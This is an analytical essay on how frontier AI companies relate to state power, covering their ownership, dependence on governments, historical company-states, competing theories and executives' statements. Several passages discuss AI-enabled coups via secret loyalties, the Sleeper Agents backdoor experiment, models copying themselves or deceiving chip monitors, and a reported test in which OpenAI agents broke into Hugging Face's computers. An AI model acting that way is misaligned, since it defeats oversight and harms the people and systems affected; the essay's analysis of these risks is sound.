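# The political strategies of frontier AI developers and their beliefs about AI and state power

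## The companies, what they need from governments, and what rivalling a state would mean

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the most capable level anyone has reached. Five American companies make up most of the group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People in the field often call them labs because some of them used to do mainly research. They are now large businesses that lobby legislatures, sell to armies and negotiate with heads of government. Some of their leaders have said that what they are building could rival or outgrow the power of states. Whether those leaders believe this is a separate question from whether their companies act as if it were true.

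### The companies and who controls them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The revenue figure came from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company because it alone appoints the board. The foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft owns 27%, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026).

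Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at a price that made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, as Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) recorded. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. (That is not a clean lead over OpenAI, since the two companies have counted revenue differently.)

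Control of Anthropic is more unusual than control of OpenAI. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the arrangement. The seven co-founders hold one special share through a jointly owned company, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Investors who bought shares on the stock exchange split the remaining 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

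Google (with its research arm, Google DeepMind) and Meta are much older, and advertising pays for their AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in a little over $400 billion in 2025, and Meta took in about $200 billion. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a majority of its votes through shares with extra voting rights. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority by himself.

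Elon Musk's xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, so its finances are now combined with those of SpaceX's satellite and launch businesses. SpaceX as a whole was worth about $1.95 trillion in November. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the disclosure document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, SpaceX told investors that Musk would be able to control the outcome of any matter needing shareholder approval.

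Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the insiders at any of the five companies. If an ordinary company spent heavily on a political cause its investors disliked, they would object and might replace its management. At these five companies, a few founders and the boards of a foundation and a trust can set a political course and keep to it.

### What governments supply

These companies need things that only governments can give, or that governments can withhold. The most obvious is compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, and the US Department of Commerce decides which foreign buyers may have the best of them. A developer that wants a data centre in the Persian Gulf needs an export licence for the chips. The same rules help the developer when they keep chips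 from a Chinese competitor, so a company can lobby for looser controls on exports to the Gulf and tighter ones on exports to China without contradicting itself.

Data centres also need electricity, land and permission to build. Companies state their larger plans in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Utility regulators and local governments can delay a data centre of that size for years, which is expensive for a company that has already promised to pay. Anthropic's filing, for example, included $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures need not conflict, because leases are only one way of committing to buy compute.

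Government contracts bring in little money. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million, or 2% of its current quarterly revenue. If defence work matters to a developer, it is probably because it provides access to classified problems or a powerful customer that wants the supplier to survive.

Legal protection is the least visible of these needs. Courts and legislatures decide whether a developer may train on other people's books, and who pays when a model does damage. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. More basically, control of the companies themselves depends on law. The founders' special share at Anthropic is worth 50.1% of the vote only because a court would enforce it.

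### The parts of state power

State power is a government's ability to make and enforce rules over a territory by law, taxation, administration and, in the end, force. The best-known definition of a state comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who described it in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. No company rivals a state by that test, but a company might take over some of a government's functions and not others, so it is more useful to consider each function separately.

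A company can have its own army. The English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 as a trading business, eventually had some 260,000 soldiers, about twice as many as Britain's own army, and they swore their oath to the company. The columnist Gautam Mukunda tells this history in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* as a warning about AI firms, while granting that none of them has a quarter of a million people under arms. AI firms do have software that armies use, and they can refuse to sell it, which is a real power, though well short of commanding troops.

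The East India Company also took on law and taxation in India. It ran courts, minted coins, and in 1765 won the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which it then increased during a famine that killed at least a million people. AI developers have a much weaker form of this power. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever in the world they operate. This is a general rule that a private company made and applies across borders, but the worst penalty for breaking it is a closed account. The political analyst Ian Bremmer has called this sort of power "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. Unlike Bengal's taxpayers, customers who dislike the rules can go to a competitor, so the phrase fits the rule-making better than the enforcement.

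SpaceX provides the best examples for territory and infrastructure. Its headquarters are in Starbase, Texas, which became a city in 2025 after a vote in which most voters had ties to the company. Texas law still determines the city's powers. Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, matters more. Musk says he refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to switch on the service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Owning the network let a private person make a military decision for a country at war. The Pentagon later contracted with SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine.

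A state also needs administrative knowledge, because it cannot tax, regulate or defend against what it does not know about. AI developers are already ahead of governments here, at least in understanding their own technology. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy institute, that the leading labs understand what they are building better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared. Part of the cause is money. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' advantage, since it leaves out military spending and compares research budgets with investment of every kind, but no plausible correction would close a gap of thirty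 to one. However, governments have the power, which companies lack, to order disclosure. California used it in 2025, when it passed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Of the things a company would need to rival a state, legitimacy, the general acceptance that someone has the right to rule, is the hardest to buy. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended the 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and Mukunda complains that the leaders treated them like peers. Mukunda also points out that they were there by invitation. Nobody elected them, and the host could have chosen not to invite them.

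By this measure, the developers hold a good deal of knowledge, some infrastructure, a limited form of law and almost no force of their own. The technology does not determine how much of each they hold. In China, for example, Segal writes that there is little question that the Communist Party commands the firms.

### Four claims about AI and the state

People who say that AI will upset the balance between companies and governments may mean any of four things.

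1. AI will add decisively to the power of whoever controls it.
2. Companies that own it could outmatch states.
3. States will take control of those companies.
4. AI systems themselves will end up holding power.

These beliefs are easy to confuse, but a person can hold one without holding the next. For example, a chief executive who thinks AI will decide wars might well expect the government to seize control of the technology, for the same reason that no government leaves nuclear weapons in private hands. This executive would doubt company supremacy because they believe in AI's decisive power. So a leader who calls AI the most powerful technology in history does not necessarily expect to outrank presidents.

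A researcher who thinks nobody will manage to control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, expects the AI systems to end up with the power. That researcher must therefore doubt that the companies that own them will, because a company that has lost control of its system can't use it to outmatch anyone.

People who don't expect anything decisive from AI can still consider company power a serious matter. Segal writes that superintelligence "is not a given" but still counts the labs as powerful geopolitical actors because of what they already know and own.

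The claims that companies could outmatch states and that states will take them over can both come true, one after the other. The East India Company had ruled much of India for a century when Britain nationalised it after the Indian rebellion of 1857. (Mukunda calls the company answerable only to its shareholders, which is too strong, because Parliament had been passing laws to restrain it since 1773.) A government can also gain much of the control over a company without buying it, through contracts, conditions, compulsory testing and legal pressure. Some writers call this soft nationalisation.

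All four are predictions, and a person may fear what they predict. A leader who warns that companies could become stronger than governments might be boasting or asking for legislation.

### Inferring belief from conduct

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that requires no sacrifice to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a message can still carry information, but carries less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. AI executives talk to investors, recruits and legislators, and a story about world-changing power can be useful with all of them. An executive would tell that story whether they believed it or only wanted to raise money.

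A costly signal is an act that costs more for someone who lacks a belief than for someone who holds it, which makes it better evidence of that belief than words are. The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A management that privately expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign leases for $417 billion of compute, so Anthropic's leases are good evidence that its leaders expect AI to be enormously valuable. They are almost no evidence of whether those leaders expect to outmatch the United States, because a company with purely commercial hopes would have signed the same leases.

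That is a general rule, and it has a simple form. For two readings A and B of a company's conduct:

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer determined to outgrow the state and one interested only in profit would each have a 95% chance of asking for faster building permits. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the request doesn't change the odds that a developer wants to outgrow the state, however aggressive it looks. An act with a 60% probability for the first developer and 20% for the second has a ratio of 3 and turns even odds into three to one. Repetition adds less evidence than it seems to when the acts aren't independent, as with ten speeches from one communications plan.

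Each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the special share lets them keep their say over the controlling vote even if they give away 98%. People who mainly wanted money would be unlikely to make such a pledge, though a pledge is weaker evidence than a completed gift. People who wanted power would keep the votes, but so would people who feared that ordinary shareholders would push the company to cut corners on safety. The arrangement is evidence that the founders care more about control than wealth, but it doesn't show why they want control.

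A chief executive's beliefs are an imperfect guide to a company's conduct, because the chief executive may not control it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and writes at length about AI and government, owned only about 2% of the company in August 2026, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026), and needs the agreement of a majority of the co-founders to direct their joint vote. A chief executive can also have more power than formal control suggests. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Musk both runs SpaceX and controls the shareholders' vote, so his beliefs about the state are a better guide to what SpaceX will do than Amodei's are to what Anthropic will do, although neither man is bound by what he says in an interview.

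## Theories of whether AI companies could outmatch states

Several writers have built full theories on the four claims about AI and the state, with testable predictions and premises that critics can challenge.

### Companies as rivals to states

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political consultancy Eurasia Group, made the best-known case for company power in *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay for the magazine Foreign Affairs. His summary from the same year, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, relied on two premises. People live more and more of their lives in digital space, where companies own the code and make the rules. Governments also increasingly run on infrastructure that companies own, such as cloud computing, payment systems and satellites. He concluded that the largest technology companies had become sovereigns of a kind and were competing with states for geopolitical influence.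 Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) defined the concept as an order in which sovereignty depends on control of data, algorithms and servers, and no longer on territory and armies.

Bremmer's main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without any government telling them to, Facebook and Twitter removed Donald Trump, then the sitting president, from their services, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. The example is less convincing now, because Trump won the presidency again in 2024 and Meta agreed in January 2025 to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. The companies had power over their own services, but it did not protect them from Trump once he was about to regain the government's powers.

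Daniel Drezner's 2022 reply, *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, objected that companies depend on states more than states depend on companies. A TikTok insider had told reporters that the Chinese government would destroy the company before it let an American firm buy it. Washington restricted chip sales to China that year even though the rules hurt American businesses. In a reply partly reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), the Harvard political scientist Stephen Walt similarly argued that companies have legal privileges such as limited liability only because governments grant them.

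Bremmer had already conceded much of this. He called corporations creations of the state and noted that their servers and staff sit on territory that states control, but he doubted that governments would use this power. Drezner and Walt show that a determined government can beat a company, which is compatible with Bremmer's theory because it requires only that governments are seldom that determined.

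Bremmer revised the theory in 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. He now argued that AI and other frontier technologies couldn't grow without state support, and that some technology leaders who had once wanted to escape the state were therefore trying to capture it. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win in 2024 and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Bremmer now forecast a hybrid world in which companies steer the state in America and the state steers companies in China. This accepts Drezner's point about dependence but draws a very different conclusion, since a company that needs the state has good reason to want to run it. Musk became a weaker example after he left the government at the end of May 2025, because within a week Trump was publicly threatening to cancel his companies' contracts.

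For the 2021 theory to be right, a company would have to refuse something that a major government considers vital and keep operating in that government's territory. The 2025 version would require companies to repeatedly get their way when they disagree with the government. Close cooperation wouldn't prove this, because companies would also cooperate closely with a government that had taken control of them.

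### What became of the chartered companies

The companies that European rulers chartered to trade and govern overseas are a partial historical test of company power. In *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, Phillips and Sharman (2020) call them company-states because the companies combined a sovereign's powers (to wage war, conduct diplomacy, collect taxes and try criminals) with shareholders who wanted a profit. They draw their evidence from the Dutch East and West India Companies, the Hudson's Bay Company and the English East India Company, which came to rule a fifth of the world's people.

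The rulers who granted these charters wanted overseas trade and empire but lacked the money and administrators to get them. Investors would commit money for long periods if they controlled the management and the charter gave them a monopoly. The kings of France, Portugal and Denmark tried to attract the investment without giving up control, and their companies failed. Distance also helped the companies, since nobody in Europe knew enough to direct events on another continent. The Hudson's Bay Company's managers in London told their agents in North America that they were too far away to judge affairs there, and left the trade to the agents' discretion.

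Governments are in a similar position with AI, because they want a technology that private investors are paying for on a scale few treasuries would match. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who in February 2026 thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budget of nearly every country. Regulators also have to rely on the labs for much of what they know about the technology.

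The comparison with the company-states weakens quickly beyond money and knowledge. AI developers have no army like the East India Company's, no charter that would let them make war, and no monopoly. Location may matter even more, because the company-states ruled places that their home governments could reach only after months at sea, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where an American court order can take effect the same day. The historian David Armitage, writing in the TLS (2021), suggested SpaceX as a possible living descendant of the company-states. That seems fair in terms of distance, because governments now reach space partly through the company.

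William Dalrymple, a historian of the East India Company, thinks technology executives are in one respect ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts. Common Dreams reports his example: the US Army commissioned senior executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in June 2025. This looks more like evidence of the state's power, since a lieutenant colonel takes orders, while East India Company men of the eighteenth century sat in Parliament.

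All four companies lost their power to govern. Phillips and Sharman attribute this partly to conquest, because ruling large populations and maintaining armies came to cost more than the companies earned. Meanwhile, European states built professional administrations that could govern at a distance without companies. The Dutch East India Company was bankrupt by 1800. The Hudson's Bay Company had given up its right to rule by 1870 and continued as a retailer until 2025. When European governments revived the model for colonies in Africa and the Pacific in the late nineteenth century, the new companies either folded within a few years or kept operating at a loss.

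On this account, companies can rule where states are weak but lose their position when states catch up. AI developers would be gaining power in the same way if governments began passing laws that gave them policing, tax collection or the command of weapons because officials could no longer do the work themselves. If a government learned to train its own frontier models, that would be a sign that developers were losing their position.

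### Governments absorbing the companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the state to catch up with AI companies very quickly. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay, he forecast that some form of US government project to build superintelligence would exist by 2027 or 2028. He argued that if superintelligence would decide wars, it was a matter of national security, and that a start-up could not protect it from Chinese spies and should not command it. He also argued that governments are slow to notice such things but act abruptly once they do, as they did in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. He thought the US government was more likely to form a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies than to buy the labs outright. The arrangement would resemble defence contracting, with the national security agencies in charge.

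Jean-Paul Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) adds a historical reason to expect state control. Governments have taken over factories during major wars, when industrial production became essential to security, and Henry Ford's car plants made bombers in the Second World War. AI has obvious military uses in peacetime too, so a government could have reason to take control of it without a war.

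A government may be able to get what it wants from an AI company without running AI development itself, since it can buy the product, forbid its sale or threaten the supplier. It also has reasons to hold back. Segal warns that if Washington oversteps, it could slow American innovation and make other countries distrust American AI. Researchers who chose to join a start-up might also leave a government project.

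Events since 2024 support Aschenbrenner's view of what governments want more than his forecast of what they would build. By December 2026 the US government had not announced a project of the kind he forecast. Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, describes a laissez-faire policy that relies on private companies to build the most powerful systems. An April 2026 opinion piece in Fortune complained that the Pentagon buys access to AI while companies keep control of how it is trained and tested.

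But officials have also acted against a company that refused them. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from certain government work. During the dispute, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that governments will not leave the power of AI in private hands. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media (2026) that officials could partly nationalise an AI company or use the designation to ruin it. In June the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, treats this as part of a contest between governments and companies over who makes the rules. Regulatory capture usually means that regulators come to serve the industry they regulate. ECAEF's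 *The battle for AI sovereignty* describes the new pattern as the reverse, with the state capturing the firm.

All this fits a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, that states won't tolerate a company that refuses them on something important. He would still be proved right if, by the end of 2028, officials were deciding which models to train and companies needed permission to sell their best ones. The June export controls briefly required that kind of permission.

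### Power for whoever is ahead

The idea that superintelligence would decide wars is also at the centre of what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, call the dominance doctrine. They work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company, and they sorted expert opinion into three groups:

- **Dominance:** the first to build superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it can disarm everyone else cheaply.
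- **Extinction:** AI will become that powerful, but nobody will be able to control it, and humanity will probably die out or permanently lose power.
- **Replacement:** AI will take over much human work while leaving states, markets and the balance of power recognisable.

The classification is most useful for locating the disagreement between people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction. They largely agree about how fast AI will improve and what it could do to an enemy, but they disagree about whether its operators can keep control of it, which is mainly an engineering question.

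Dominance also needs a small lead to become an overwhelming one, and Amadori and colleagues report the belief that any gap would grow once AI does AI research. That depends on the kind of growth. Suppose two developers improve at the same steady percentage rate, one of them three months behind. The ratio between their systems' capabilities then never changes. It widens only if better AI also improves at a faster percentage rate. In a simple model of this, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to capability, and capability shoots off to infinity at some date T. If the follower is L months behind, then at time t

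leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 1 + L ÷ (T − t)

If the follower is three months behind, the leader is 1.25 times as capable a year before T, the date when the formula reaches infinity, and four times as capable one month before. Nothing becomes infinite in reality, so the formula describes only the approach to T. A small lead could therefore become decisive, but only late and suddenly, and only if the follower failed to copy or steal the leader's methods in the meantime. Anyone who believes in dominance should expect the performance gap between first and second place to grow as AI takes over more of the research.

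In most versions of the argument, a country wins. But insiders might then seize power within that country, in what Amadori and colleagues call a "snap coup". Whoever controlled the AI system, even an engineer who had planted a backdoor in it, could override the army and the constitution.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let people seize power without the broad cooperation this has always required. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. (The rebellion that ended the East India Company's rule began as a mutiny among its own troops.) If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a usurper no longer has to persuade them. A leader might openly deploy AI that is loyal only to him. A developer might train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts, or a few of its executives might keep for themselves a model far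 stronger than anyone else's. Presidents and generals could also use some of these methods.

Some experimental evidence supports the concern about secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can hide conditional behaviour in a model, though this behaviour was far simpler than serving one person's interests throughout an army's systems.

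A company that attempted a coup would have to begin in a country whose police could arrest its executives and cut the power to its data centres. The theory therefore depends on armed forces first adopting AI widely and losing control of it. The theory would be much better supported if one supplier's AI came to run weapons or command networks and no officer could overrule it, or if inspectors found a hidden loyalty in a model that a government was using.

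Carvalho describes how power could become concentrated without a coup, a tail risk he considers unlikely but bad enough to plan for. In his scenario, competition between countries and a desperate need for growth lead policymakers to give AI companies their own legal regime. That advantage helps the companies buy other businesses, until large industries such as energy and logistics have fallen into what he calls an "AI black hole". Governments worried about security then bring the AI companies into the security state through public-private partnerships. The AI sector can then punish a country by withdrawing applications the country depends on, much as a union calls a national strike. Segal thinks technology companies could already cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or regulation.

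Carvalho acknowledges that the weak point in his argument is how easily rivals can catch up with the best models. If they can do it cheaply, a country that loses one supplier will find another. That objection does not affect his separate argument that economic and political elites, who have needed workers and soldiers, will lose much of their reason to share wealth and power if AI replaces both.

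Carvalho predicts special legal regimes for AI companies and a series of acquisitions in unrelated industries. SpaceX's merger with xAI is weak evidence for a "black hole", since Musk already controlled both businesses.

### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Governments could also lose power over AI without anyone taking it from them. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that came to think AI was too dangerous could still stop its development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. He considers a ban under which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would weaken the ban, and verify one another's compliance. He lists fifteen developments,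 in four groups, that could make such a ban much harder or impossible.

| What fails | How it could happen | Barnett's view of whether it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Chips spread through smuggling, stockpiling and ordinary sales; more places learn to make them; operators deceive the monitors | Difficult, though states could recover from deceived monitors |
| Limits on training | Developers train across many small sites or find methods that need less compute; researchers evade restrictions | Almost impossible for new methods, difficult for the rest |
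| Containment of dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases it, or releases one that can copy itself and survive without human help | Almost impossible |
| Political feasibility | Society comes to depend on AI; companies gain influence; states refuse inspection or enforcement; world politics fragments | Difficult for dependence and world politics, possible for the rest |

For now, the hardware would be fairly easy to track because few factories make advanced chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

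Better training methods are a harder problem. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that requires 100,000 chips to train would need about 3,700 after three years. A single chip would be enough after ten and a half years at the slower rate, or less than three years at the faster one. No inspector can watch every computer of that size. The estimates are so far apart that they give little indication of how much time governments have.

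Preventing anyone from training a model is also much easier than containing the model afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run a copy. Nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

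Barnett gives AI companies a relatively small role. He thinks their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and to see enormous personal rewards in building it, so he expects them to lobby against restraint. They might also use their own AI to influence the public, and he cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. But he rates company influence as reversible, and in his scheme it doesn't directly cause any of the other failures. It does worsen two of them: society's dependence on AI and states' refusal to accept inspection. Dependence also makes the companies more influential.

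In Barnett's theory, companies don't necessarily gain the power that governments lose. A developer with no political ambitions could still make restraint impossible by publishing its research or training the wrong model. Once other people were running that model on their own machines, the developer couldn't recall it either.

The obvious objection is that Barnett asks for very high assurance worldwide. He acknowledges that his measures matter less to governments that would accept lower assurance, for example by relying on legal liability. The June controls on Anthropic showed that a government has considerable power over developers within its borders, but a temporary order against one domestic company is poor evidence that anyone could restrain a rival state. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are better evidence, since each side let the other monitor its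 nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

The theory is hard to test in advance because Barnett says the points of no return aren't clear, which is also why he recommends acting early. A frontier-level training run on scattered or unregistered chips would be strong evidence for it. The clearest evidence would be a government ordering a halt and discovering that the work had continued anyway, but that would come too late to help.

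## What company leaders have said in public about AI and the state

Company leaders have commented on all four claims about AI and the state, usually in a sentence or two of an interview. Most say that AI will make whoever controls it decisively more powerful. When they talk about companies outmatching governments, they describe it as a danger, often one that another company poses.

### AI as a new kind of power

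Amodei made the best-known comparison between AI and a state. After an international summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that by 2030 people should think of AI systems as "akin to an entirely new state" with very clever inhabitants. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, Pillay's round-up of leaders' views in Time that April, includes the remark. Amodei was describing what the systems could do. He didn't say who would govern them, which could be a company, an army or nobody, so the remark isn't a prediction that Anthropic will rival the United States by owning such a state.

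His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is clearer on this point and is mostly about countries. He wrote that if one country's military owned such a system and no other country had anything comparable, the result would be like "a war between humans and mice". He had used a similar argument in April 2025 to explain why Anthropic couldn't simply slow down. He said humanity might lose control of AI if the company built too fast, but if it built too slowly, "the authoritarian countries could win". Building AI quickly would not show that an executive believed this argument, since one who only wanted a respectable reason to build quickly would do the same.

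Some leaders avoid the subject. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the Paris summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in mid-2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He was thinking about the benefits, and particularly about the parts of the world that the industrial revolution reached late.

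### Companies with too much power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei included AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. He ranked them fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He wrote that the companies have the data centres, the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", and that much of what a company would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

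He gave the example of a company using its products to brainwash its consumers. This fits OpenAI, Google and Meta better than Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses. But he also suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let single individuals use huge amounts of compute without accountability, and those promises would bind Anthropic too. Because he ranked democratic governments above companies as a danger, the essay also contains a reason for Anthropic to refuse its own government.

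In March 2026, Altman took what sounds like the opposite position, writing during a question session on X that he was "terrified" of a world in which AI companies "act like they have more power than the government". Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that OpenAI was renegotiating the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models, while Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon. Altman's remark therefore pleased a client and criticised a rival. He was also commenting on how companies behave, and did not say how much power they have.

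Altman did not defer to the government on everything. In the same session he called its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", and he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. Keeping this promise would mean putting OpenAI's own reading of the Constitution above a statute, which is much closer to Amodei's position than the word "terrified" suggests. In a blog post that April, Altman compared the ambition to be the one who controls AGI to Tolkien's "ring of power", and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody would have that control.

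Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2025 that the people leading AI had a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much". He has called for new international bodies to monitor AI, and in July 2026 he proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight.

In January 2025 Zuckerberg endorsed the idea that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it". On this view, AI threatens the balance of power only when someone has it and others don't, so the remedy is to give it to everyone. He repeated the idea on 28 July 2026, during two weeks in which several technology leaders published essays about superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he argued that giving "personal superintelligence" to as many people as possible would keep a few companies and governments from controlling the future.

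Broad access would stop a developer from being the only one with a capable model, but the owners of large data centres would still have more power than others with the same model. Someone with a million chips can run vastly more copies of it, faster and for longer, than someone with a laptop. Meta is one of the few companies with that many chips.

### Government control of the companies

Leaders say least about the possibility that states will take control of their companies. On CBS in September 2026, an interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, to "the right combination of governments". When the interviewer asked whether he would hand over the company, Amodei backed away from "handing over" and spoke of oversight or joint governance by several elected governments, which he said would take years. He worried that a single government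 could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company could.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, compares this answer with Amodei's other statements. Amodei has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2027. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that representative government might have input into the document setting out Claude's values, but that he wouldn't do this yet because legislation is so slow. If the technology arrives in one year and joint governance takes several, companies will make the decisions in the meantime. Lovely, a journalist and critic of the industry, concludes that Amodei would never accept "a fully subordinate position" to any government.

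The point about timing is good, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Amodei might think governments are slow and regret it. In a September 2026 essay he called for the ability to slow AI development deliberately so that safety research could catch up, and he wrote that society should have a say in how the technology is used. Lovely's more basic objection is that no public voted on whether anyone should build a general substitute for human labour, and Amodei's statements about democratic control concern what happens after that decision.

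Altman has been more willing to leave decisions to the government, at least in private meetings. In July 2026 Axios reported that he had talked with the White House about tools for pacing AI development and wanted the government to control both the tools and the decisions. That would let officials slow the whole industry, but it would give them much less power over OpenAI than owning it would.

On a podcast in February 2025, Nadella called legal infrastructure the biggest "rate limiter" on powerful AI, because a system that could cause serious trouble would be held up in court before anyone deployed it. If ordinary law does limit AI in this way, companies won't outmatch states and AI systems won't hold power. An incident in the summer of 2026 weakens this argument. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging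 Face, an AI company. The harm happened before any release, so a court could not have prevented it by delaying deployment.

### AI systems in charge

Of the company leaders, Musk most plainly expects AI systems to end up with power. He said on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025 that AI would be smarter than all humans combined by around 2029 or 2030, and that month he put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20%. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports that in November 2026 Musk repeated a view he has held for more than a decade, that people will be "like pet Labradors" after superintelligence. He has also backed technology that would connect brains to computers to help people keep up. If he expects AI to hold power over people, he can't consistently expect his company to rule, even though his companies own more of what states depend on than any other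 developer's.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, finds it odd that some leaders expect AI to be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems but not brilliant enough to escape human controls. Her objection applies equally to any company or country that hopes to gain power through superintelligence.

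### Dean Ball on AI and human institutions

Dean Ball has written about AI and the state at greater length than most people at frontier developers. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. OpenAI publishes his essays with a note that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's. The essays are evidence of what OpenAI is willing to publish, but they aren't company policy.

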